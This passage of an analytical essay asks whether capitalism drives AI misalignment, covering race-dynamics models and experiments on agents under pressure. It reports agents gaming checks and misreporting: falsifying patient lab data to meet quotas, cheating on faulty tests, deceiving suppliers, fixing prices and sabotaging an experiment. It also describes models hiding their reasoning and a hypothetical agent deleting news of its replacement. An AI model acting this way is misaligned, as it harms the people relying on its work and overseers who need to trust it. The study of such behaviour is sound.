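An *optimiser* is a system that searches for whatever scores highest on some measure. If the measure is money, Marx's formula M–C–M′ resembles Bostrom's paperclip machine. The goal is fixed and has no stopping point, and it doesn't matter whether the commodity is cotton or strawberries. The goal is also partly protected from change, because shareholders can replace an executive who loses interest in profit. One difference is that Bostrom expected machines to gather resources as a means to some other end, while in Marx's formula gathering resources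 is the end.

The novelist Charles Stross took up this comparison in *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a talk at a hackers' congress in Leipzig in December 2017. He called corporations "very old, very slow AI's" and dated their invention to some time between 1553 and 1844, when Britain began to let anybody register a company for a fee. He argued that each has an overt goal, such as making batteries, and an implicit goal of earning revenue, which it needs to survive. A corporation usually earns revenue by pursuing its overt goal, but sometimes it is easier to make money by changing its surroundings. Carmakers, for instance, lobby for wide roads and few trams because those conditions help their business. Stross described the 1.25 million road deaths each year as a side effect of the drive to sell cars.

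According to Boing Boing's *llcs are slow ais* (2017), Stross thought that billionaires who fear runaway AI are projecting onto computers their fear of the businesses they nominally control. But he recognised that the comparison between companies and AI has limits. Companies have several agendas, including those of whoever is in charge. Governments can also regulate them, as they did when they made carmakers fit seat belts and crumple zones. The United States broke up AT&T's telephone monopoly and split its local network into seven companies, though most of them have since merged again. But regulators may come from the industry they supervise, or act late. Stross thought the European Union's rule about cookie notices on websites, which took effect in 2011, would have been a good idea in 1993.

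Companies also depend on people in a way that the paperclip machine doesn't. Marx explains in *Capital Volume II* that the capitalist has to buy labour and materials, put both to work, and then find someone to buy the product. Workers can strike, or resign and tell the press why, and customers can stop buying.

Companies often don't survive long. Stross reported that the typical life of a company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, had fallen from 60 years in the 1950s to less than 20, mostly because companies acquire one another, and the capital continues under a new name. This suggests that if anything here resembles an immortal optimiser, it is the system and not the firm. But agentic misalignment involves choosing a harmful act, and capitalism as a whole doesn't choose anything. It has no plans or beliefs, and couldn't hide a message from anyone. It works more like natural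 selection, which produces creatures that look designed although nobody designed them.

Capital may not always depend on workers. In *Inhuman Power*, Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff (2019) re-examine Marxist theory in light of AI, which they consider a kind of machine that Marx could not have anticipated. They argue that AI is on course to become capital's ultimate weapon, and that it would either make humanity obsolete or turn it into a species of transhumans who work for a wage until the heat death of the universe. In their view, only a communist revolution could prevent this. Khreiche's *Book Review* (2020) is about a capitalist project "beyond and without human involvement".

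If machines did all the work, a company would resemble Bostrom's machine much more closely, since nobody could go on strike. It is less clear who would buy the products, because people without wages could buy little. Companies might trade mainly with one another, and it is debatable whether that would still be capitalism. Automation plausibly weakens workers, but the claim that only revolution can help is much harder to support, because governments could still tax or break up companies as long as they depended on voters.

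### Chiang's devil and Alexander's black holes

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang had made the same comparison a little earlier to cast doubt on the fear of AI. *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017) starts from Elon Musk's example of an AI that is meant to pick strawberries and destroys civilisation to make room for strawberry fields. Like Müller and Cannon after him, Chiang found it odd that such a clever machine would lack the ability to ask whether its plan was a good idea, which he called *insight*. He then concluded that we already live among machines without insight, namely corporations. The people who run them presumably have insight, he wrote, but under capitalism they aren't rewarded for using it, and they learn to replace their own judgment of what is good with whatever the market decides.

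Chiang argued that one could just as well imagine a superintelligence as a kindly genie or a mathematician lost in theorems. He said technology billionaires imagine one that grows exponentially and crushes its competitors because that is how they behave themselves. He didn't think the fear was a ploy to distract the public, because then Mark Zuckerberg should have been the loudest voice, and Zuckerberg was fairly complacent about AI. Chiang worried instead about the power of Google, Facebook and Amazon, and he wanted companies to rethink how they practise capitalism without abandoning it completely. Schneier on Security quotes his later and blunter version, that "most fears about AI are best understood as fears about capitalism".

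The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander accepted and extended the comparison in his 2018 reply on Slate Star Codex, *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*. He argued that evolution optimises for reproduction and politics for electability, and that both, like capitalism, ignore most of what people value. The people at Facebook, he wrote, know that offline friendships matter, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge.

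Alexander objected to Chiang's conclusion, because a resemblance between two things doesn't show that either is unreal or impossible. People call the Pentagon's budget a black hole, but that doesn't make astronomers doubt that black holes exist. Stars work much like fusion power plants, but that doesn't show that engineers will never build a fusion plant. He also distrusted the diagnosis of projection. He had known amateur therapists to make it when a patient feared that her husband hated their children. They told her she must unconsciously hate the children herself, then learned that her husband was abusing them. Alexander added that the theory of dangerous AI came from Bostrom in Oxford and Yudkowsky, who he believed was living in Chicago at the time, and that Silicon Valley took it up later.

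Several of Alexander's readers protested that Chiang was writing about capitalism and using AI only to illustrate it, which is true of most of the essay. But Chiang also wrote that the fears, though sincere, needn't reflect a real threat, and he based this mainly on a theory about why billionaires have them. Alexander was right that this isn't enough. Chiang's point about the harmless mathematician does address the danger itself. Another reader answered it with a version of instrumental convergence, arguing that even a machine whose only goal was to prove theorems could use the atoms in human bodies to pursue it.

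Chiang's comparison partly supports the people he was criticising. He expected any truly intelligent machine to have insight, but by his own account a large company can behave as if it had none, even though it contains thousands of people with insight. If that can happen in a system made entirely of people, it is hard to see why it couldn't happen in a machine.

Stross drew a more modest lesson, that the law will struggle to keep up with software that changes every few weeks. Uber was eight years old and had spread across the world by the time European judges ruled that it was a taxi service. This is a good argument, and it would hold even if corporations were nothing like AI, because it depends only on regulators being slow. In the same talk he forecast that self-directed AI was not coming any time soon, which now looks less convincing.

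### Couldry's diagnosis

In his Jacobin essay, Couldry makes a claim about causes, but he first defends the technical fears, which he thinks rest on careful argument. His example is a blog post of 6 September 2026 by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. One fear in the post is that *recursive self-improvement*, the process behind Good's intelligence explosion, could leave people with no control over where AI is going.

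Couldry finds another fear more alarming because the danger is already here. OpenAI had relied on reading a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out as it works, to see what it was doing and why. Pachocki reported that this is becoming less reliable as models get better at manipulating their own reasoning. British government researchers did find other evidence of how OpenAI's latest model was going wrong, but Couldry thinks the problem goes beyond any one test, since OpenAI has made a machine clever enough to undermine our belief in anything it tells us.

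Couldry argues that in any reasonable world this would be reason enough to stop developing such models. Pachocki proposed only to pace self-improvement, and called it "the only way to remain at the AI frontier". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also wrote about pacing. Three weeks after the post, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had been about to release. Couldry is relieved, but wonders what a company would decide under heavier pressure, such as just before Anthropic's possible $2 trillion stock-market flotation.

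He therefore asks what disease could make a chief scientist reason this way, and his answer is capitalism. He thinks extraordinarily powerful computation developed almost exclusively for economic ends will inevitably conflict with the broad goals of human life, including staying alive. Loss of control is only the most dramatic example. In his view, commercial AI is already predatory because companies have trained it on almost everything people have written or made.

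Couldry has good evidence that competition affected a decision, since Pachocki described a serious danger and then gave keeping up with competitors as a reason to carry on. But this doesn't explain the danger itself. No shareholder asked for a model whose written reasoning is a poor guide to what it does, and OpenAI would presumably prefer one it could check. Competition may explain why the company kept building after it found out about the danger, and perhaps why it had no better method ready.

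The word "inevitably" is too strong as well. Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra must have cost OpenAI money. Couldry could answer that a disaster would have cost more, so the company was still protecting its profits. But if releasing a model and withholding it both count as signs of the profit motive, neither is much evidence for the theory.

### Must the economy change first?

*The Questions Concerning the Ethics of AI*, published in the online journal &&& (Triple Ampersand) in February 2026, makes a more radical version of the argument. It claims that AI cannot be aligned until people have transformed the economy that produces it. It argues that capitalism divides people into owners and workers with opposed interests, so humanity has no single set of values for AI to follow, and "human values" tacitly means the values of the existing order. On this view, a chatbot that refuses to explain how to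 make a weapon treats violence as a matter of individual conduct, while the arms industry carries on as before. Humanity would have a common interest with which AI could align only once production served social need.

The author proposes a useful test for any ethical worry about technology: whether it would disappear if everybody owned the means of production together. The test works well for software that ranks job applicants. People worry about the software's fairness because they have to compete for wages, and the worry would matter much less without that competition.

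It works less well for alignment, where the author ends up asking instead whether AI serves the interests of socialism. Suppose AI is meant to do so, and a workers' council has an agent allocate hospital beds by need. The agent reads that the council is going to replace it and deletes the message. This is the same failure as in a private firm. Like the firm, the council needs a way to instill its intentions in the agent and a way to check whether it has succeeded.

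*Capitalism is only the first of our problems*, a forum post, puts alignment before economic reform. Its author agrees that competition will push employers to replace people with AI whatever their personal convictions, much as Marx would have predicted. But a basic income, or giving workers a share in the machines, would help only if the machines did what people wanted. A misaligned agent would still be a problem if a cooperative owned it. People probably need both alignment and a fair economy, and neither seems to guarantee the other. Waiting for socialism before working on alignment would be especially risky if models really are close to improving themselves.

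Other writers who drew on Marx argued in 2024 that AI is already controlled by a small and powerful minority. In their view, people imagine that AI has a will because they can't see how it works, as they once did with steam engines and home computers. They therefore overlook the officials and executives who set the pace of its development. The writers wanted citizens to have a say, as when protesters in San Francisco stopped the police from deploying armed robots in 2022.

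These writers are right that somebody decides how fast the industry moves. But people can direct an industry without controlling everything it makes. George Stephenson engineered the railway from Liverpool to Manchester, and on its opening day in 1830 the locomotive *Rocket* ran over and killed a member of parliament. Similarly, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment while its human colleagues were in charge of it.

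### A builder without shareholders

Someone who calls capitalism the underlying problem might mean that misaligned AI would not exist without it, that capitalism makes misalignment worse, or only that capitalism and misaligned AI are alike. The first two are causal claims, and one can test them by asking what would happen if someone other than a capitalist company built the same technology.

The pressure to hurry would probably remain without capitalism. The Soviet Union had no shareholders, and it still raced the United States to build nuclear weapons. A government that expects a rival's AI to bring military superiority has at least as much reason to rush as a company that fears losing customers. Couldry includes national economic competition among the ends that make AI dangerous, but socialist countries have competed too. A Marxist might reply that the Soviet Union raced only because capitalist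 powers threatened it, but that wouldn't explain why the Soviet Union and China, both socialist, fought over their border in 1969.

Planned economies also have a poor record on safety. Soviet planners gave whaling fleets production targets and paid bonuses to crews that exceeded them. Between the late 1940s and the 1970s, the fleets killed about 180,000 more whales than they reported, although the country had little use for much of the catch. In 1983, tests at a Soviet nuclear plant in Lithuania showed that lowering the control rods could briefly increase a reactor's power. The operators at Chernobyl did not understand this danger, and it contributed to the explosion there in 1986.

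Defenders of socialism can fairly answer that the Soviet Union was a dictatorship in which reporting bad news was dangerous, and that democratic public ownership might do better. The US Navy has run nuclear-powered vessels since the 1950s without a reactor accident, while the Soviet Navy had several. Both navies were state organisations in the same arms race, so something other than shareholders must explain the difference, such as discipline and a willingness to admit faults.

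A public laboratory would also face the technical problem of specifying its goals, since nobody has found a reward that captures everything people care about. The whaling targets had the same defect, even though the crews were human and knew what whales were for. The Ideas Letter's *Socialism After AI* presents AI's instability as a challenge for socialists in particular, whose usual responses include nationalising the leading firms and connecting their models to a planning apparatus. People discover what AI is for only after deploying it, and side effects appear where nobody planned for them.

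The whaling fleet had no owners to enrich, yet it resembled the paperclip machine at least as closely as any corporation does. This suggests that the likeness Chiang and Stross noticed comes mostly from giving a powerful system a narrow target. Profit and quotas are both very common targets of that kind.

Public developers exist, though they are far from the frontier. Schneier on Security describes Apertus, a model that Swiss public institutions built using only licensed data, existing public computers and renewable hydropower. Apertus shows that developers don't have to take people's work without permission, so Couldry's complaint about training data seems to be about incentives. It doesn't show that a public model would make a safer agent. Researchers could put Apertus through Anthropic's blackmail scenario, but if it behaved well they would have to work out whether it was better aligned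 or just less capable. It might also behave well because its licensed training data contained fewer stories about rebellious machines, which Kutasov and colleagues believe taught other models to blackmail.

China is a less useful comparison because its leading laboratories are mostly companies too. But Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders point out that Chinese developers, under a different political and economic system, give away smaller and cheaper models, partly in the hope of gaining national influence. This suggests that incentives affect what people build.

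Misaligned AI would very probably exist without capitalism. It is much more plausible that capitalism makes it worse. Schneier and Sanders note that the big developers have worked hard to make AI better at using email and the web, but seem less interested in getting rid of its flattery, which customers like. They also imagine an AI assistant that could give each doctor more time with patients, or let managers give one doctor five times as many patients and fire the other four. They present this as a question of market incentives, but it also affects safety, because firing four doctors leaves four fewer people who might notice when the assistant does something wrong.

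A socialist can hold this view without dismissing the technical danger. Leigh Phillips, in Jacobin, wants both organised labour and state regulation to address AI's dangers. The potential benefit depends on how much competition lowers standards, which researchers can measure.

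## Does competition make AI systems and their makers less safe?

Developers may lower their standards for fear of falling behind competitors. People who study AI call this pressure *race dynamics*. AI agents may also behave worse when they have to compete for customers, but that claim is about machines and needs separate evidence. Critics of capitalism make both claims, but Nick Bostrom, from the existential-risk camp, co-wrote the best-known mathematical model of race dynamics.

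### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

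A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival wins and its AI works, and 0 if anybody's AI causes a disaster. Here *e* stands for *enmity*, which ranges from 0, where the team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams with μ = 1 and *e* = 1 don't know their own or each other's capability. If both choose total safety, each has a 50% chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team cuts its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5% and its expected payoff rises to 0.595 × 0.9 = 0.536. The other team's expected payoff falls to 0.405, which gives it a reason to cut safety too.

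The teams have no reason to cut safety further once both reach 0.5, where each expects 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A team that went down to 0.4 would get 0.595 × 0.4 = 0.238, and one that went back up to 0.6 would get 0.405 × 0.6 = 0.243. Economists call this a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that neither team can gain by changing course alone. The chance of disaster is now 50%, and both teams are worse off than if both had stayed safe.

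The general formula comes from weighing a tiny cut in safety, ε. It raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. But it also adds ε to the risk in the one case in *n* where the team would have won anyway, *n* being the number of teams. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = μ/(*en*), or at total safety if that comes to more than 1. With μ = 1, the chance of disaster is:

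| Number of teams | Full enmity (*e* = 1) | Half enmity (*e* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% |

A higher μ makes the race safer, because skill then matters more and cutting corners gains less. More surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know each other's capability. In the example, this knowledge raises the risk from 50% to 67%. The leader then takes only as much care as its lead over the runner-up allows. This is worrying for an industry that publishes its test scores, although the result concerns knowledge of rivals' capabilities, not their precautions.

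This model applies to two ministries as well as to two companies, because it doesn't assume that the teams want a profit. The enmity between them could come from a stock-market flotation, from nationalism, or from a sincere belief that nobody else is fit to build AI. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between teams and encouraging them to merge. This advice would suit someone who wants a single public laboratory, but it fits badly with strong antitrust enforcement, a common proposal for curbing the AI companies, because breaking up a developer could add teams to the race.

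The model also assumes that precautions always slow a team down, that one race settles everything, and that no customer or regulator punishes carelessness. The assumption about speed matters most, because if a safer product were also a better one, a team could win by being careful.

### Do people behave like this?

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), Fernández Domingos and Han had 338 people play a simple version of such a race in pairs. In each round, a player chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more right away. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

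The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and that a person's general attitude to risk would affect how they played. The results supported neither prediction. When the researchers looked for other patterns, they found that people were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so. People who were behind also seemed to choose it more, but that result was statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not in another.

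These patterns need to be tested again, because the researchers found them after their hypotheses had failed. Since every player had a rival, the experiment can't show whether competition made people less careful than they would have been alone. The results do suggest that carelessness can spread from one competitor to another once a race has begun.

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), language models played a similar game with two to five players, and the effect of adding competitors depended on the model. Some models could recite the rules correctly but lost track of the state of the race, so their choices may not have been strategic.

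### Agents with targets to meet

Most experiments on AI agents pressure them with a target, not a rival. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) contains 40 workplace tasks in which an agent might break the rules to reach a performance target. In one, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to join a clinical trial, but the database held 55 patients and only 30 qualified. An agent running on the Chinese model MiniMax M2.7 treated the other 25 patients' laboratory results as possible "data entry errors" and overwrote them all with better ones.

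The researchers have since updated the benchmark to cover 12 newer models. Claude Opus 4.7 committed no violations in 80 runs, although a true rate of up to about 9% remains possible. GPT-5.5 committed them in 21% of runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 44% and xAI's Grok 4.20 in 63%. When the researchers mentioned the target without telling the agent that it had to meet it, every model except Claude still committed violations in at least 15% of runs. When they later asked the models to judge their own misconduct, most recognised the bulk of it as unethical. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) likewise found that agents give up safety rules when they can't reach a goal within them, and that models with stronger reasoning do so sooner because they construct justifications.

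None of this evidence isolates the effect of market pressure. Nearly half of the benchmark's tasks are medical, and a hospital in a planned economy could set the same quota. In two of the most revealing tasks, both academic, the agent had to check whether data passed a statistical threshold and then write a report. Models broke the rules in 67% of runs when the report was for a journal and in 4.5% when it was for renewing a research grant.

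The differences between developers are also hard to attribute to competition, because the companies face much the same market, yet their agents' rates of misconduct range from zero to 63%. Newer models weren't reliably better. The rate rose from 6% to 21% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5. It fell in five of the nine product families that the researchers followed, though often by too little to rule out chance.

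### Training for applause

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested conditions closer to a market. The title alludes to an essay by Scott Alexander in which the demon Moloch stands for competition that leaves everybody worse off. El and Zou had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, each write pairs of sales pitches, election statements or social media posts. GPT-4o-mini played twenty people with different personas, who chose the version they preferred. The researchers trained each model on the winning messages, and in a second version of the training they also taught it to predict the audience's reasons. GPT-4o then checked new messages for false or harmful content.

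Training made the messages more popular and, in most cases, less honest, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The largest change was in Qwen's social media posts, where the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. In Llama's posts, that share fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. The percentages in the paper's abstract are relative increases, which make most of the changes look much larger than they were. For example, a "14.0% rise in deceptive marketing" means that Llama's misleading pitches went from 2.28% to 2.60% of the total.

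The abstract also pairs election figures that don't belong together because they come from different models. It reports a 4.9% gain in votes, which was Llama's, alongside Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism. The training that produced those increases raised Qwen's votes by only about half as much.

El and Zou didn't run a version without a competitor, in which the audience rated one message at a time. Since the same model wrote both messages in each training pair, the contest was mainly a way of finding out what the audience liked. A monopoly, or a health ministry that wanted popular leaflets, could train a model this way and would probably get some of the same exaggeration. A critic of capitalism can fairly answer that markets are the reason so many organisations chase approval. That may be true, but this experiment studied models and didn't test why organisations seek approval.

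### Simulated markets

In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o agents buy and sell goods whose quality only the seller knew. The platform fixed the prices. A seller made $4 on a good product sold honestly and $6 on a poor one passed off as good. When customer ratings were the only restraint, the sellers made about 46 fraudulent sales per run.

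In another version, sellers could attach a guarantee. They put up $8 on anything they advertised as high quality and lost the money if a buyer successfully challenged the description, which turned the $6 profit from fraud into a $2 loss. Fraudulent sales fell to about 14 per run, and both sellers and buyers ended up better off. This experiment is the strongest support here for the structural reading, because changing the rules of exchange was enough to make the same agents behave more honestly, without retraining the model.

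The researchers then sent the sellers messages about rising fees, a debt crisis or a price war. Without guarantees, fraud was about equally common under all three. With guarantees, it almost disappeared under the fees and the debt crisis but stayed at about 8 sales per run in the price war. Competition may therefore weaken the effect of guarantees more than other financial pressures do. The evidence is thin, because there were only five runs of each kind and their results varied a great deal. The sellers also couldn't change their prices, so the price war existed only in the messages.

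Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business, runs a longer simulation called Vending-Bench, in which a model manages a vending machine for a simulated year and tries to make as much money as possible. Claude Opus 4.7, which had a clean record on the benchmark by Li and colleagues, used deception in this simulation. Its successor, Opus 4.8, did not, but it also earned less, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The later Claude Fable 5 again used deception, telling a supplier about a cheaper offer that didn't exist, according to *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. In another of the company's simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

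If honesty costs money, competing developers have a reason to tolerate some dishonesty, but honesty doesn't always cost money. Distill Intelligence's *Andon Labs* reports that GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 without deception in a version of the test where several models compete. *Evolving Deception*, a 2026 study of agents bidding for work, similarly reports that explicit permission to deceive made agents fabricate more without helping them win.

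The competitive version of Vending-Bench doesn't isolate the effect of competition either. Another profile of the company, also titled *Andon Labs*, quotes instructions that told each agent about its competitors and also threatened to shut down the less profitable ones. The most striking misconduct in these contests was forming cartels, which is hard to blame on competition because a cartel is an agreement to stop competing. In a July 2026 contest, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). TechFeed reported that the model finished first with about $7,400.

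### Cheating among teammates

Standards can also fall among agents meant to cooperate. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave more than 20,000 AI agents programming problems in which one test wrongly failed correct code. An agent could report the fault, or it could break its instructions and cheat by writing code designed to pass the test.

Seven percent of the agents working alone cheated, compared with 33% of those in teams in the first round, before any agent had seen a teammate's work. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When agents working alone received the same sentence, 30 of 68 (44%) cheated.

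Teammates' examples had a much larger effect. Among agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Marking a cheat as rejected helped only partly. An AI reviewer turned down all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw them cheated anyway. Warnings from honest teammates worked better. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

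Models also differed here. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

These experiments had no customers, prices or rivals, and neither did the 100 research agents described in The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. One agent found that it could make a mathematical conjecture trivially true by redefining the symbols in it. The platform automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent proofs. A workers' cooperative would have the same problem if it let its agents learn from one another in this way.

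Both Vaid's agents and the people in the race experiment responded strongly to what someone else had just done. If companies respond the same way, a shortcut that one company gets away with might spread through the industry even when the others are under little commercial pressure. No experiment has tested this on companies, but their executives have written about how they see one another.

### What the companies say about competition

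In *An Alien Mind*, the essay that Couldry criticised, Pachocki (2026) says OpenAI is pursuing self-improving AI to stay at the frontier. He adds that he doesn't think the research community as a whole should greatly speed up. The teams in the race model are in the same position, since each has a reason to do something that all would be better off not doing.

He mainly gives reasons other than profit for wanting to stay at the frontier, and a public laboratory could give the same ones. He writes that OpenAI sought far more computing power from about 2017 partly so that it could influence what AI does to the world. He also thinks the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is that people will need them to defend against dangerous AI built by others.

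Pachocki believes no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common, but he also wants to go beyond the self-imposed pacing that Couldry found inadequate, with compulsory safety standards that auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

In his account, commercial and safety interests sometimes coincide. OpenAI hid its models' written reasoning from users mainly to avoid having to train that reasoning to look respectable, since that training might have taught the models to disguise their intentions. Hiding the reasoning also made the models harder for other developers to copy.

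Dario Amodei of Anthropic warns in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) of a "race to the bottom" in which commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous. He wants to slow down now because AI has begun to speed up its own development, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. He thinks a more capable swarm could cause catastrophic damage, and he says less severe incidents have happened at Anthropic too.

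Amodei proposes that every leading company give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, that companies in democracies agree on standards and a limit on how fast they develop AI, and that governments then seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for anyone else. The other steps depend on other companies and governments, and Amodei notes that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support.

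Anthropic's strategy is to start what Amodei calls a *race to the top*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says that when people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He considers the race to the bottom "very real" but thinks a race to the top can counteract it. He concedes that the strategy works best for a company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds everybody up.

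These are a chief executive's impressions of his own company's influence, and Amodei offers no measurements. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with him about commercial incentives but points out that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei wants to slow down. Karpf doubts that the industry should be left to regulate itself. In the race model, a leader can put more into safety than its pursuers can, and would gain from an agreement that stopped them from catching up, which makes Amodei's position less surprising.

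### What the companies have done

Both companies have also loosened safety commitments because of their competitors. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the document that sets out which safeguards its models need. In the new version, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to check first that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

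Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its promise to hold back models if its safeguards weren't ready, whatever other companies did. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that such unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were pressing ahead.

This is the clearest evidence that competition lowers developers' standards, since the companies said so themselves. But the evidence is about their promises, and a weaker promise doesn't always lead to a more dangerous product. A company might also cite competition when it has other reasons.

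OpenAI's conduct that autumn suggests the opposite. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. It had already announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning in August. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra. In November, Anthropic disclosed that it had also delayed training, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

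So companies in a fierce race can stop without an agreement that their rivals will stop too. But OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days and followed an alarming failure, and by December the company had a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on the market. A company that would accept an 11-day delay might not accept a six-month one while a rival overtook it. Choosing a long delay before anything had gone wrong would be a harder test.

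### Safety that sells and safety that doesn't

Anthropic almost eliminated blackmail by its models in the original test, mainly through better training, while it was competing for customers and preparing to sell shares. This is strong evidence against the claim that only economic change can help. Whatever is wrong with the company's incentives, they didn't prevent it from finding this fault, publishing it and largely correcting it.

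The case was favourable, though. The remedy took few resources, so it hardly slowed the company down. Customers also had good reason to want it, because they would not pay for an agent that might blackmail their executives.

A price-fixing agent is different because it makes money for the firm that deploys it at the expense of the firm's customers. Developers have less commercial reason to train out price-fixing, and may lose sales if they do. The guarantees in the simulated market worked by making sellers bear the cost of fraud, which suggests that changing the rules could help where better training isn't profitable.

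Preventing a loss of control over AI is probably more like preventing cartels than preventing blackmail. The precautions are slow and expensive, customers can't easily tell whether a developer has taken them, and most of the people a failure would harm are not the developer's customers.

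## Does talk of extinction serve the AI companies?

In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX called for AI development to slow down because it might endanger humanity, while their companies continued developing it. Many critics concluded that warnings of extinction must be good for business. They meant at least four different things: the warnings might advertise the product, distract people from harms AI already does, invite regulation that favours the largest firms, or express the outlook of a small and wealthy group. Each charge needs its own evidence, and most could be true even if every executive sincerely believed the warnings.

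### Advertising by alarm

Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin that talk of extinction serves as advertising for the AI companies. He calls it *criti-hype*, a term Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for criticism that both relies on hype and adds to it. Investors who hear that a machine could kill everyone may conclude that it is capable enough to do ordinary work such as accounting. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* had made the same charge in May, when Anthropic and OpenAI were issuing warnings while raising capital at historic levels.

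Seymour has no doubt that Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger believe what they say. But he thinks the danger gives developers a reason to build AI, since conscientious people can tell themselves that somebody worse will do it if they don't. Fears like this helped justify founding OpenAI in 2015 as a competitor to Google's laboratory DeepMind.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes a similar point in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He criticises a plan that Scott Alexander wants to keep as an option. Under this plan, the more careful companies would build very powerful AI as fast as they can, use their lead to make it safer, and release it only when less careful rivals are about to catch up. Buterin sees little practical difference between this and an openly nationalist race, because in both cases people speed up because they believe they are the good ones.

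The most convincing version of the charge is that companies use the risk of extinction to justify building faster. A serious risk of extinction is, on its face, a reason to stop. It becomes a reason to hurry only if others will build the technology anyway. That belief is convenient for a company that wants to keep building, so it deserves at least as much scrutiny as the risk itself.

Seymour also addresses the danger itself, arguing that a language model has no more goals than a thermostat, and that researchers call a regular pattern in its output a goal and then treat that description as a cause. But in the labelling experiment by Lynch and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8's answers depended on what it had read about their consequences, and a thermostat's behaviour never depends on information of that kind. For Bostrom's argument, a system needs little more than this dependence to count as having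 a goal.

### Looking away from present harms

Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, doesn't think it matters what the executives believe. She argues that talk of extinction is a convenient way to avoid discussing harms people already know about. She also finds the timing suspicious, because the September warnings came just as opposition to data centres was growing across party lines and some schools were banning AI from classrooms.

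The charge that talk of extinction serves the AI companies is older than this scare. In June 2023 a *Nature* editorial, discussed in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, told the Guardian that month that the executives signing public warnings were among the few people who could pause AI if they wanted to. El Louadi also thinks the fear distracts from the companies' power.

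In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (2025), Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp of the Berlin organisation AlgorithmWatch argue that the distraction might suit a company because the risk of extinction doesn't affect anybody's business plan. Either AI stays under control and profits are safe, or it doesn't and profits no longer matter. By comparison, a rule about the water a data centre uses would cost money next year.

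Talk of extinction serves the AI companies only as long as it leads to nothing expensive for them. A pause in development, or the ban on superintelligence that Bernie Sanders wants, would cost them far more than any rule about water use. The claim that such talk serves them does fit a company that funds research on distant risks and faces no binding restrictions as a result.

### Rules that suit the leaders

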